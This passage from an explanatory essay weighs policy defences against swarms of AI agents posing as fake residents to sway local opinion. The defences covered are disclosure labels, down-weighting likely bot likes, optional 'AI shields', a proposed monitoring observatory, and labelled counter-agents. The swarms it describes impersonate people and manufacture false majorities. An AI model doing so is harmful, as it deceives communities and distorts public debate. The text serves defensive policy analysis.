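Disclosure rules have a more basic weakness, because an operator who is willing to invent 70 residents is unlikely to label them. Authorities can use the rules to punish operators only after someone has caught them. Even honest labels may disclose the wrong thing. In the experiments described earlier, labelling messages "AI-generated" did little to make them less persuasive. A label reading "One person runs these 70 accounts" would be much more informative, because the neighbours could correct their count of how many people want loose dogs. It also would not apply to a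 resident who used AI to fix her spelling.

### Ranking, revenue and public monitoring

To make fake activity less profitable for platforms and operators, Schroeder and colleagues propose paying nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, publishing audited figures on bot traffic, and giving artificial engagement less weight in rankings. Regulators could enforce such rules by removing noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores.

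A site can make good use of an imperfect detector by giving less weight to likes from accounts that are probably artificial. Suppose a post in favour of loose dogs has likes from ten neighbours and 70 agents, while a post against them has likes from 30 neighbours. If the site counts each like in proportion to the chance that a person gave it, and rates the agents' accounts as 90% likely to be artificial, their 70 likes count as seven. The first post then scores 17 and ranks below the second. A neighbour whom the detector wrongly flags keeps her account but loses most of her vote. She may never find out, so companies should tell people when they have flagged an account and let them appeal. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues recommend disclosing flags promptly.

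Another proposal is optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let users hide them. This would give users more control without requiring platforms to delete anything. But an operator could misuse the tool by reporting real opponents as bots, and the users who need it most may never switch it on.

All of these measures depend on people outside the platforms being able to check the results. Stuff (2026) calls access to platform data a first step, and Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *IO Factory* that nobody can identify a campaign from isolated messages. An American researcher who sees only public posts may not know which accounts a platform has removed, how many people saw them or whether the same operator was active elsewhere.

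Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to collect this evidence. It would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. Its members would agree on standards, share data in ways that protect privacy and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use the reports to decide on penalties, but the observatory would not impose any itself. If several members searched independently, they could compare the campaigns each had found to estimate how many they had all missed.

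The proposal would fill a gap, since much of the public evidence now comes from companies that choose what to disclose. Its main difficulty is political, because domestic politicians and parties are among the biggest sources of manipulation and platforms may not want to anger them. Governments could also misuse new powers to punish platforms selectively. An observatory that depended on one government for funding or data might find it easier to report on foreign operators than on the ruling party.

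### Should defenders use agents too?

Schroeder and colleagues consider using AI agents to counter malicious ones when other defences fail. These defensive agents would carry clear labels naming their source, and would intervene only after someone had confirmed that a campaign exists. They could correct false claims or warn a community about tactics it was likely to face. The researchers call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign.

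The base-rate problem makes that condition essential. If a government sent agents to answer every account flagged by the detector in the earlier example, slightly more than half of those accounts would belong to ordinary people, some of whom might stop posting. Even accurate agents could fill a forum with so much artificial text that neighbours had trouble finding one another.

Honest agents also can't reverse a false majority by outnumbering it, because seventy labelled agents in favour of leads would rightly count as one voice. They could be more useful by giving residents a fact to check. If the parks office had held a ballot, a single labelled reply with the result, 120 to 80 for leads, would help the silent members more than another 70 opinions.
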